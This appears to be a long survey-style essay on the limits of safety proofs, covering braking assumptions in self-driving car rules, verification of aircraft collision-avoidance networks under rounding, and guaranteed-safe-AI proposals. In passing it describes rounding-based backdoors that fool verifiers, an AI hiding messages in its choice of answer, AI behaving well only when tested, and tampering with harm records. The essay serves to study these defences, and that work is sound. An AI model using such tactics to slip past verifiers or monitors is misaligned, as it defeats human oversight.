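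Recent research mostly keeps the RSS formulas and changes the numbers. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how traffic will move, infers limits on acceleration and braking from the recorded paths of road users instead of fixing them in advance. This makes the numbers more realistic for ordinary traffic, but people rarely brake as hard as they can, so such records may understate how hard the car ahead could brake in an emergency. Even a perfect record of following distances wouldn't show which ones are unreasonably short.

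*ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to generate difficult test situations, but argues that the RSS distances are too conservative for that purpose. Testers want situations in which a collision is barely avoidable, and many that are classified as dangerous under RSS are easy to escape. *ScenePilot* therefore replaces the distances with ones closer to the physical limits, while accepting that caution is desirable in a guarantee for cars on the road.

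*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to cars that run some of their driving functions on remote computers. Response time matters more for these cars. In the dry-road example, an extra tenth of a second would add about 3.5 metres to the safe distance.

In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to answer the objection about friction. They argue that values cautious enough for ice severely limit a car on dry asphalt, while values suited to asphalt are unsafe on ice. Every two seconds, their system uses an AI model to classify the road surface in the front camera's view as dry, wet or snowy. It then uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, respectively, to set limits on braking, steering and following distance.

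In simulated tests where the car ahead braked to a stop, a car with fixed dry-road values succeeded in 44 of 54 runs overall, but in only half of the runs on snow. Its following distance was usually long enough, but it braked and steered too hard for the surface and slid out of its lane. The adaptive car succeeded in all 54 runs. Yang and colleagues did not test a car with fixed snow values on a dry road, so the results support the claim about danger better than the claim about crippled driving.

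The adaptive car's guarantee now depends on the car labeling the road surface correctly. After training, the model identified the surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, but those images came from the same simulator as the training images, and the friction values were calibrated there too. Real wet roads differ from one another, and the system has no label for ice. If a frozen bridge looked merely wet, the car would use the wrong friction value, even though the proof would still be valid. Koopman and colleagues' proposal to consider temperature and maps would help in that case.

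Mobileye plans to launch its own robotaxi service in one American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026). Mobileye (2026) says that in March the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for cars that drive themselves under set conditions. The recommendation is evidence about how the company manages safety, but not about what value of b_max the cars use or how often real drivers exceed it.

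### Whether to choose the most cautious value

One way to end the dispute over numbers would be to adopt the most pessimistic value anyone credible proposes. For b_max, the most pessimistic assumption is that the car ahead can stop instantly. In the dry-road example, this raises the safe distance from 30 to 69 metres. It removes the objection that 8 is too low, and it even covers one of Koopman and colleagues' examples, in which a boulder falls onto the road and stops the car ahead instantly.

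Choosing pessimistic values for the braking parameters doesn't cover every case. A car could slide down into an icy valley, up the other side and then backwards into the car following it, and no value of b_max, the hardest the front car is assumed to brake, allows for that. There may be no usable pessimistic value for b_min, the least the following car is assumed to brake, because the safe distance grows without limit as braking approaches zero. Larger gaps absorb small errors in measuring distance, but they don't help if the sensors miss the car ahead.

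Longer gaps greatly reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car takes up 5 metres, a lane moving at 25 metres per second can carry about 2,600 cars an hour with gaps of 30 metres, 990 with gaps of 86 metres and 120 with gaps of 727 metres. Human drivers would also pull into the longer gaps, and the cautious car would have to brake each time to open a new one. Past some point, then, extra caution shifts risk and delay onto other people, who have as good a claim to object as the specialists who wanted a safer number.

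The most cautious value is still right where it has little downside, such as on a short icy hill where everyone is already driving slowly. Elsewhere, choosing values by region is better, provided that the company measures how often the car picks the wrong region in emergencies. Suppose the road is actually icy for one in every 1,000 hours that a car treats it as dry. If abrupt stops ahead are ten times as common on that ice, because cars slide into each other, then about 1% of those stops will happen while the car is using the wrong value. The average over all driving would understate how often the premise fails in an emergency by a factor of ten.

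Mobileye has accepted a principle that would make such figures easier to demand. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) write in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a provider must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. For following distance, that would mean publishing the values of b_min and b_max for each kind of road, the evidence for them, and the rate at which real cars fall outside them. Engineers and regulators could then dispute the evidence and the rate that the company had decided to accept.

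## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: proofs about ideal arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks make the disputed assumption that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round their numbers. The standard example in neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees a second. The developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft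 lose their vertical separation. It calculates a score for each advisory from the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and both aircraft's speeds, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can misbehave on inputs between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of an early prototype that hold for every input in a region. One property is that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, and each aircraft is travelling at 960 feet per second or more. The proofs covered 42 of the networks and took just under eight hours of computing. Verifiers have since become much faster. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural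 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), they took between one second and one minute to solve many of the ACAS Xu problems.

### From infinitely many inputs to a few cases

A verifier can't try every input, so it uses algebra to look for a counterexample. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs:

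y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

(They describe the output as always identical to the input. That is true in their example, where x is not negative, but for negative x the network returns −x.)

Suppose we want to prove that no x between −1 and 1 gives a y above 1.5. The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. Each outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the claim. A verifier that stops here is incomplete, because it can fail to prove a true claim. A complete verifier goes on to split the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y equals x. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the claim holds.

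Within each case the equations are linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether they have a solution. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them by allowing temporary violations of the ReLU rule, repairing them one at a time, and splitting on a neuron only after five repairs. Once it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined the rest. The head-on property needed about 52,000 splits across the 42 networks.

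### When the order of addition matters

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2^24), this format can represent only even numbers. Suppose a neuron has to add 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. If the computer adds them in that order, it rounds the first sum from 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, and the final answer is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the answer is 1. A drone that turns whenever the answer exceeds 0.5 would fly straight if its computer used the first order and turn if it used the second, even with the same network and the same input.

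Rounding also causes errors with numbers of ordinary size. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use instead of a ReLU. In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as x rises from 15 to 15.000003.

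Reluplex also rounds numbers in its own calculations. Katz and colleagues chose floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps, their program measured the accumulated error and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They write that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. The detached claim about the drone therefore needs the premises that rounding did not make the verifier's result wrong and that it will not change the network's advice in flight.

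The second premise would be unnecessary if the verifier proved a slightly stronger result, namely that the score for "clear of conflict" always exceeds the lowest score by more than rounding can change the difference between them. This requires a proven limit on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, warn that adding a small safety margin without such a limit guarantees nothing.

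### Proofs that rounding defeated

Jia and Rinard looked for failures in networks that classify images. They used a complete verifier called MIPVerify to check whether small changes to an image could alter its classification. They darkened each image until MIPVerify only just reported that no such change existed, and then searched for one. They tested 64 images with five common ways of running the calculations and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these.

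Those images were deliberately borderline, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images, within the distance certified as safe.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that the errors can extend beyond borderline inputs. They designed networks in which rounding made MIPVerify lose a small but important number and declare a whole region safe when part of it was not. An attacker could use this weakness to hide a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Adding a tiny random change to the network's weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues suspected that others were possible.

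Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a later kind of backdoor that is triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of addition or the precision of the numbers. Even a flawless verifier can't detect such a difference if it reasons about exact arithmetic, where the order of addition never matters. An inspector's tests could also miss the backdoor if the customer's machine ran the network differently.

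Murray's own experiments show when this should worry a user. He examined a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. The certifier compares the lead of the network's chosen answer with the most that lead could shrink. Suppose a network scores "3" two points above "8", and a unit change in the image can alter that lead by at most five points. A change of size 0.3 can then reduce the lead by at most 1.5 points, so the answer stays "3". The certifier overestimates the network's sensitivity, so a user might hope that the extra margin absorbs the rounding errors.

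In ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes to the input between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size, whereas the usual standard for these networks is between 0.141 and 0.3. At the usual standard, his search refuted none of the certificates for the test images. He then altered the weights to greatly magnify the rounding errors without affecting the certifier's calculations. The altered network for handwritten digits was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For a network that classifies colour photographs, it refuted 370, or 7.9%. These are minimum figures because the search could have missed some false certificates.

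So how much the rounding objection should lower confidence depends largely on who chose the network's weights. A company that trained its own network in the usual way has little reason to lower its confidence much, but one that bought a network from a supplier it doesn't trust has good reason to, even if the verifier, theorem and rounding hardware are the same. The Lean checkers posed a similar problem, since a rare fault matters much more when someone is searching for it. Murray did not test ACAS Xu, but its networks came from ordinary training, so rounding is probably not the main threat to the head-on property.

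### Repairing the proof

Murray repaired the certifier by calculating a limit on how far rounding can move the network's scores anywhere within the permitted change, and requiring the lead to be large enough to cover this rounding error too. The repaired version rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual standard.

Repairing the certifier reduced the share of test images it could certify from 95.7% to 95.5% for handwritten digits and from 46% to 19% for colour photographs. Running the network at higher precision and measuring the actual errors raised the share for photographs to 33%. With 16-bit numbers, which are less precise, the repaired certifier could not certify any images.

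The new proof assumes that the computer follows the standard rules for rounding, which some runtimes don't, and that the network uses functions such as ReLU that add no rounding error. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. These premises are much easier to check than the assumption that a computer never rounds, which everyone knows to be false.

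As another remedy, Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network to numbers coarse enough that the computer can remove every rounding error. They also think verifiers should state what they require of the software that runs the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard language for describing verification problems, adopts a similar principle. By default, a problem uses the number types of the actual network. A verifier may treat the numbers as exact only if the person posing the problem explicitly allows it. This lets a reader find the disputed premise, though it doesn't make the proof stronger.

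A more direct approach is to verify the program that the computer will run, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code whose correct verdicts were known. On average, the verifiers got 11% right and 3% wrong and reached no verdict on the rest, so about a fifth of the verdicts they gave were wrong. At present, this approach removes a doubtful premise about arithmetic but requires trusting a less reliable tool.

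Verifiers for neural networks have ordinary bugs as well. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on networks with hidden counterexamples, and exposed bugs in three well-established tools. According to Murray, current versions of these and several other tools still assume exact arithmetic. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, several of whom develop such tools, say in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that the field has treated programming-language questions as secondary to efficient algorithms.

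### Whether the property is the right one

Even without any rounding errors, the proofs would not show that a drone following ACAS Xu avoids collisions. In the head-on property, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet or pass in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways. The property is still a useful check, because a network that advised "clear of conflict" here would be badly wrong. But advice that could prevent the collision has to come much earlier.

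Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft and found the system unsafe. This result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which concerned the advice at a single moment.

Even a counterexample doesn't always show that a network is at fault. One property in *Reluplex* required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks. The developers accepted this because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even if that was to turn. Another property failed because a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The verifier found counterexamples in both cases,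 but people had to decide whether to change the network or the requirement.

The main dispute of this kind is about robustness, the property that small changes to an input never alter the network's answer. Researchers often prove it for image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes too small for a person to notice. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

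They point out that a certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within a given distance of the input, but not that the answer is right. A classifier that calls every image a cat is perfectly robust. If an attacker has altered a picture of a stop sign so that the network reads it as a speed limit sign, the altered picture can have a certificate too, which guarantees that further small changes won't correct the mistake.

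A certificate also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Murray's standard for handwritten digits allows changes of up to 0.3, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing all 784 pixels in an image by the same amount d gives a total of √784 × d, or 28d, so the certificate covers a uniform change in brightness only up to 0.3/28, or about 1% of the range. Brightening the picture by 2% would hardly be visible but falls outside the guarantee, and a slight rotation can too. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, similarly contrasts the narrow attacks that researchers study with practical disturbances such as rain and fog.

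*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the certificates as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. It also argues that they end a long cycle in which researchers propose a defence against known attacks and others soon find an attack that defeats it. A certificate rules out every attack within its limits, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can improve security, but they think the word "guarantee" will make users complacent and lead them to neglect other precautions. They support this claim about behavior with argument rather than measurements of users. VIPER's buyers faced much the same problem with the word "proved". Cullen and colleagues' technical points are stronger, and they are compatible with treating the guarantee as a minimum requirement. Failing such a test reveals a real weakness,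 but most of the safety question remains open even after a system passes.

Robustness is easier to interpret for ACAS Xu than for photographs, because ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities. A small change to the distance could represent a sensor error of a few feet, and engineers can measure the size of such errors. But the advice can't be robust everywhere, because it has to change somewhere between an intruder that requires a turn and one that doesn't, and a tiny error close to that boundary will change it. A sensible specification has to define where changes are acceptable, which depends on how dangerous each wrong advisory would be.

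Specialists can settle the dispute about rounding by calculation. They can search for counterexamples, bound the errors and prove a stronger theorem, and people who doubted the original proof can check whether the new one addresses their objection. Such proofs can't settle whether robustness is enough. Part of that question is factual, such as how often fog makes a particular network misread a sign. The rest is about which failures matter and how many of them people will accept, as with the choice of braking limits in RSS.

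The two disputes should therefore lower confidence in different claims. The rounding objection lowers confidence that the deployed network has the proved property, by a little or a lot depending on where the network came from. Cullen and colleagues' objection doesn't affect that confidence, but it lowers confidence in the assurance claim that the network is safe enough to use. Suppose that 1% of a camera system's dangerous errors come from tiny changes to pixels and 99% from weather, dirt and unfamiliar objects. Even a flawless proof of robustness that accounted for every rounding error would then rule out at most 1% of the dangerous errors. If attackers were likely to target the camera, tiny pixel changes could cause a much larger share of those errors, and the same proof would be much more useful.

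## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a contested model of the world

To prove that a drone following ACAS Xu's advice avoids collisions, engineers need both the networks and a model of how aircraft move. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar proofs for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. The proofs would cover what a system's outputs do to the world, so they require a mathematical model of the relevant part of it. Specialists disagree about whether anyone can build models good enough for such proofs to mean much.

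The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that an output satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to examine the system's outputs.

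Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give as much assurance as a proof. Users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A system might also behave well only when it detects signs of a test. A proof would also cover untested cases, provided that the world model covers them.

### A DNA order

Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's 17 authors, wants engineers to design systems so that a specified class of attackers provably can't break specified safety rules. One of his examples is a DNA synthesiser, which makes DNA molecules to order. A biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper, a small trusted program, stands between the AI system and the synthesiser.

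Suppose a hospital's AI system orders a 300-letter sequence for a diagnostic test. The specification is that the machine makes only sequences on the list of permitted sequences. In the world model, the machine makes exactly the sequence in each command, and commands reach it only through the gatekeeper. The AI system sends the gatekeeper the sequence with a proof that it is permitted. In this case, the proof can be as simple as "entry 4,127". The gatekeeper looks up that entry, compares all 300 letters and passes the command on if they match. If one letter differs, the machine makes nothing. The check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require anyone to trust the AI system.

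The board judged entry 4,127 to be harmless, and the proof doesn't establish that it is. Nor does the proof rule out a customer buying several permitted fragments and joining them into a sequence that the board would have refused. A microbiologist who points this out is challenging the step from "the machine makes only permitted sequences" to "nobody can use the machine to obtain a pathogen", not the theorem or the world model.

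The 2024 paper also describes a more ambitious version, in which the world model covers the relationship between molecular structure and disease, and the AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. This version would be more useful because it could approve a new medicine that no board had listed, but it requires a theory of which molecules make people ill.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

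Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal hasn't solved the problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says that proving DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

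Omohundro replies that he and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose earlier paper Hatfield-Dodds was criticising, wanted a machine that enforces a list of sequences and never proposed a system that works out which ones are safe. That is a good defence of the machine, but the more ambitious version in the 2024 paper, which both men also signed, does need such a system, so the objection still applies to it.

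Andrew Dickson, another critic, points to the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

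Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers that the model doesn't need that much detail. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If nothing the model allows is harmful, nothing the real system does is harmful. Suppose a chemical tank must stay below 60 degrees. A sound model that only limits the temperature to below 50 is enough to show that the tank is safe, even though it can't predict the temperature at any given moment. A limit of 500 would also be sound, but too loose to show this.

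For viruses, Ammann suggests checking every protein that the virus's genes encode against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This check is far easier than simulating a body, so it answers Dickson's claim that such a simulation is necessary. But it would reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. It is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the chemical analysis treats any uncertain pairing as one that could let the virus in. It also covers only human infection, so a sequence that encodes a toxin, or a virus that destroys wheat, could pass.

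The critics doubt that anyone can make overapproximations of complicated systems that are tight enough to be useful. The same kind of cautious model can keep a car 727 metres behind the one in front. Whether a model can be both cautious and useful probably depends on the field. Ammann herself says the approach suits fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains.

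Omohundro's main argument is that engineers could design machines that are easy to prove things about, as programmers can with programs, so people needn't verify the world as they find it. (He blames De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's attack on program proofs for setting computer science back by decades.) The permitted list shows how much this can achieve, since it replaces a hard question about biology with an easy one about matching letters. However, the approach works only for what the designer controls. One critic asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The program's designer didn't design the server, and a proof would need a model of every system the program might contact.

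Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can then name the assumption they reject. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, and an explicit model can still leave something out, as the model of the Wi-Fi handshake did.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models are too. This argument seems weaker, because a verifier has to cover every plan, while an attacker has to predict the results of only one. A model inside a neural network is also of little use to a verifier until people can extract and audit it.

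If a world model might be wrong, one can discount the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a property proved over n steps should then hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at 0.001, that is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. But ε has to come from outside the proof, as does the chance of a collision when the brakes fall short. A critic who sets ε at 0.01 gets 37% after only 100 steps.

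*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for a British research programme, adds a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs. If they don't match, a more cautious backup controller can take over. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks the model, so it is useful even with a guarantee, though one critic objects that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The monitor can't prevent an accident, however, if the accident is the first observation that contradicts the model.

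Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the synthesiser on the bench is the one described in the proof, since the factory may have substituted a part or someone may have tampered with it. Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular device if the hardware resists tampering, but also lists the problem among those that need more research. This kind of objection doesn't invalidate the proof, but it means the proof may not apply to the buyer's machine.

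### People as part of the model

The proposal is partly meant for AI systems that might be able to manipulate their users. Critics ask how anyone could make a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that a system must not exploit it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. This works for the DNA synthesiser because the gatekeeper will refuse any sequence that isn't on the list, whatever the operator types.

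The method doesn't work for a chatbot that must never cause harm. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading a reply, it allows them to do something terrible after reading "Good morning", so no reply passes. To approve any reply, the modeller has to rule out some reactions, which requires the claims about psychology that the method was supposed to avoid. Ammann accepts much of this, and doesn't think the approach is promising for safe chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

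She proposes instead to limit how much an AI system can communicate. A system could hide a message in its choice between equally good answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all satisfy the specification, choosing one can convey 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the system must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. This approach doesn't require a model of psychology. However, few practical problems have exactly one acceptable answer, and Ammann allows a weaker version that only limits the number of bits. Acting on even a correct and unique answer may be unwise if the specification left out something people cared about.

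### Acting under rival models

Often several world models fit the evidence, and specialists disagree about which is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a safe way to act without settling the disagreement. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory that fits the data. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee rejects every action that any member considers too risky, then no action it approves is too risky according to the right theory.

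In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the method uses credences, updated by Bayes' rule, to decide which members to listen to. Suppose three hypotheses about a proposed action remain:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.0435, which is the credence-weighted average probability of harm. The cautious bound is 0.2, which is the probability of harm under C, the hypothesis with the largest product. An operator who blocks every action with more than a 5% chance of harm would allow this one if they used the average, but block it if they used the cautious bound.

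The average is still the best estimate of the chance of harm for someone with these credences, just as it was when pooling opinions about SETH. The 0.2 is a limit that holds even if C is true, in which case the average would understate the risk almost fivefold. An operator who chooses the cautious bound is deciding how much protection to have, and can do so without believing that the chance of harm is 20% or changing their confidence in any hypothesis.

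Bengio and colleagues prove that the largest-product rule eventually gives a true upper limit, under three conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one unchanging source, the hypotheses must make different predictions, and the true hypothesis must start with a credence above zero. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. An AI system that learns while acting breaks the first condition, because its actions affect what it observes next.

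A second theorem drops that condition. The hypotheses are ranked from highest credence to lowest, and each one stays if its credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses that stay. With α at 0.1, all three stay and the bound is 0.2. Raising α to 0.25 removes C, because its credence of 0.2 is less than a quarter of the total of 1, and the bound falls to 0.01.

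So a great deal depends on α. For the bound to hold at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's initial credence. If that credence was 0.2 and the operator wants 95% assurance, α must be below 0.01. The operator doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so they have to decide how low an initial credence to guard against.

A small α makes the method very cautious. Suppose a fourth specialist proposes a hypothesis under which the action is certain to cause harm, and it gets a credence of 0.02 while the other credences shrink in proportion. The average rises only from 0.0435 to about 0.063. The second method keeps the new hypothesis, so its bound rises from 0.2 to 1. The largest-product rule still selects C, so its bound stays at 0.2. Under the second method, anyone who can get a small credence assigned to an alarming hypothesis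 can then stop the system from acting, so someone has to judge which objections are credible before calculating the bound.

Bengio and colleagues tested each of these rules in 10,000 runs of a simple game. A program chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game explodes if a reward is too high. When α was close to 0, the program rejected almost every option, so explosions were rare but it earned little. Explosions became frequent as α approached 1. At intermediate values, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward. The results therefore give no strong reason to prefer the cautious rule unless the operator cares far more about explosions than about rewards.

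The game also couldn't test the most doubtful assumption, that the true hypothesis is among those considered, because its designers had included it in the program's 1,024. Outside a game, the right hypothesis may be one that nobody has thought of. If the real chance of harm is 0.6 because of a mechanism missing from A, B and C, the bound of 0.2 is wrong. More data may not correct it, because the data will raise the probability of whichever of the three predicts the observations best, and that one may still be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues hope that later versions can use partial explanations, such as a short account of how something might go wrong, so that no single hypothesis has to describe everything correctly.

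They also note that calculating the credences exactly is usually impractical, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the AI system that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. A limit on the risk of each action also allows the total risk to build up. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 actions is about 93%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that blocking most of the individually unsafe actions of software agents that carry out transactions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

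### When people disagree about what counts as harm

The three hypotheses gave different probabilities for the same event. People can also agree on every probability but disagree about which events are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people dispute whether borderline cases count as harm.

Bengio and colleagues let the hypotheses include different interpretations of a safety instruction. That makes sense when the uncertainty is about a fact. If a hospital tells its AI system to avoid "risky sequences", there may be a 70% chance that the hospital meant only pathogens and a 30% chance that it meant toxins too. Someone could ask the hospital and update these probabilities.

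But suppose a patient needs a gene therapy that uses a modified virus. Two members of the biosafety board agree that the virus has a 1% chance of spreading and that the patient has a 40% chance of dying without it. The first thinks the machine must never create such a risk to the public. The second thinks that withholding the treatment is the greater harm. One could give each view a credence of 0.5 and calculate an average, but the 0.5 would be a voting weight rather than the probability of a disputed fact, so no experiment could change it. Giving each member half is a decision about whose values count, and it needs its own justification.

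The cautious rule works even worse here. If the board applies the strictest view to each option, making the sequence is unacceptable to the first member and refusing it is unacceptable to the second, yet the machine must do one or the other. The rule seemed workable for A, B and C only because everyone assumed that blocking an action is harmless. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Such a specification gives a definite answer, but the second member would object that it treats the patient's death as the acceptable baseline.

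Learning the specification from people's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data fit more than one account of what people want, however much data there is. And if an AI system has to limit a measurable substitute for harm, the substitute may stop tracking harm. For example, a hospital's infection register stops being a good guide to infections if a system that must keep the number low finds a way to stop staff from filling it in. Bengio and colleagues show that as long as the records are accurate, evidence can't separate "harm happened" from "someone recorded harm". With a small enough α, their second method keeps both hypotheses, so the system could avoid even a first act of tampering with the records, provided that one of the hypotheses counts tampering as harmful.

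Some disputes that seem to be about values are partly about facts. The board could ask the first member whether the treatment would be acceptable if the chance of spread were one in a billion. If the answer is yes, better evidence about the virus might help the members agree. If the answer is no, they need a procedure for deciding. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation, and Ammann's programme calls for research on deliberation and on bargaining methods for combining people's preferences. A fair procedure can give the losing member a reason to accept the result, but it isn't evidence that the treatment is safer.

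### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, Ammann's programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described by its own funder. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

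In May 2026 Ammann published a revised plan. AI had progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and redirected the programme towards making society more resilient. It is focusing first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Some theoretical projects have closed, while others continue, including one on certifying AI agents. ARIA is still accepting applications for cybersecurity work.

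The change of direction is weak evidence about whether ambitious world models are possible, because neither of Ammann's reasons is that researchers tried to build them and failed. But it moves the programme into an area where its critics have fewer objections. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though he denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. A model of a program's inputs and possible attackers is also much smaller than a model of disease.

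Outside ARIA, the more ambitious guarantees remain a research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that methods for quantifying safety in this way are not yet common or practical for the most advanced AI systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that run-time monitoring is the only approach already used in production, and its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. Like Tolmach and Klaus, the review warns that automatic translations into formal specifications often get the meaning wrong.

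That warning is relevant to an assumption behind ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The assumption is right about proofs, but AI is also supposed to help write the world models and specifications. Ammann acknowledges in the plan that the benefit from AI still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is, and the plan funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

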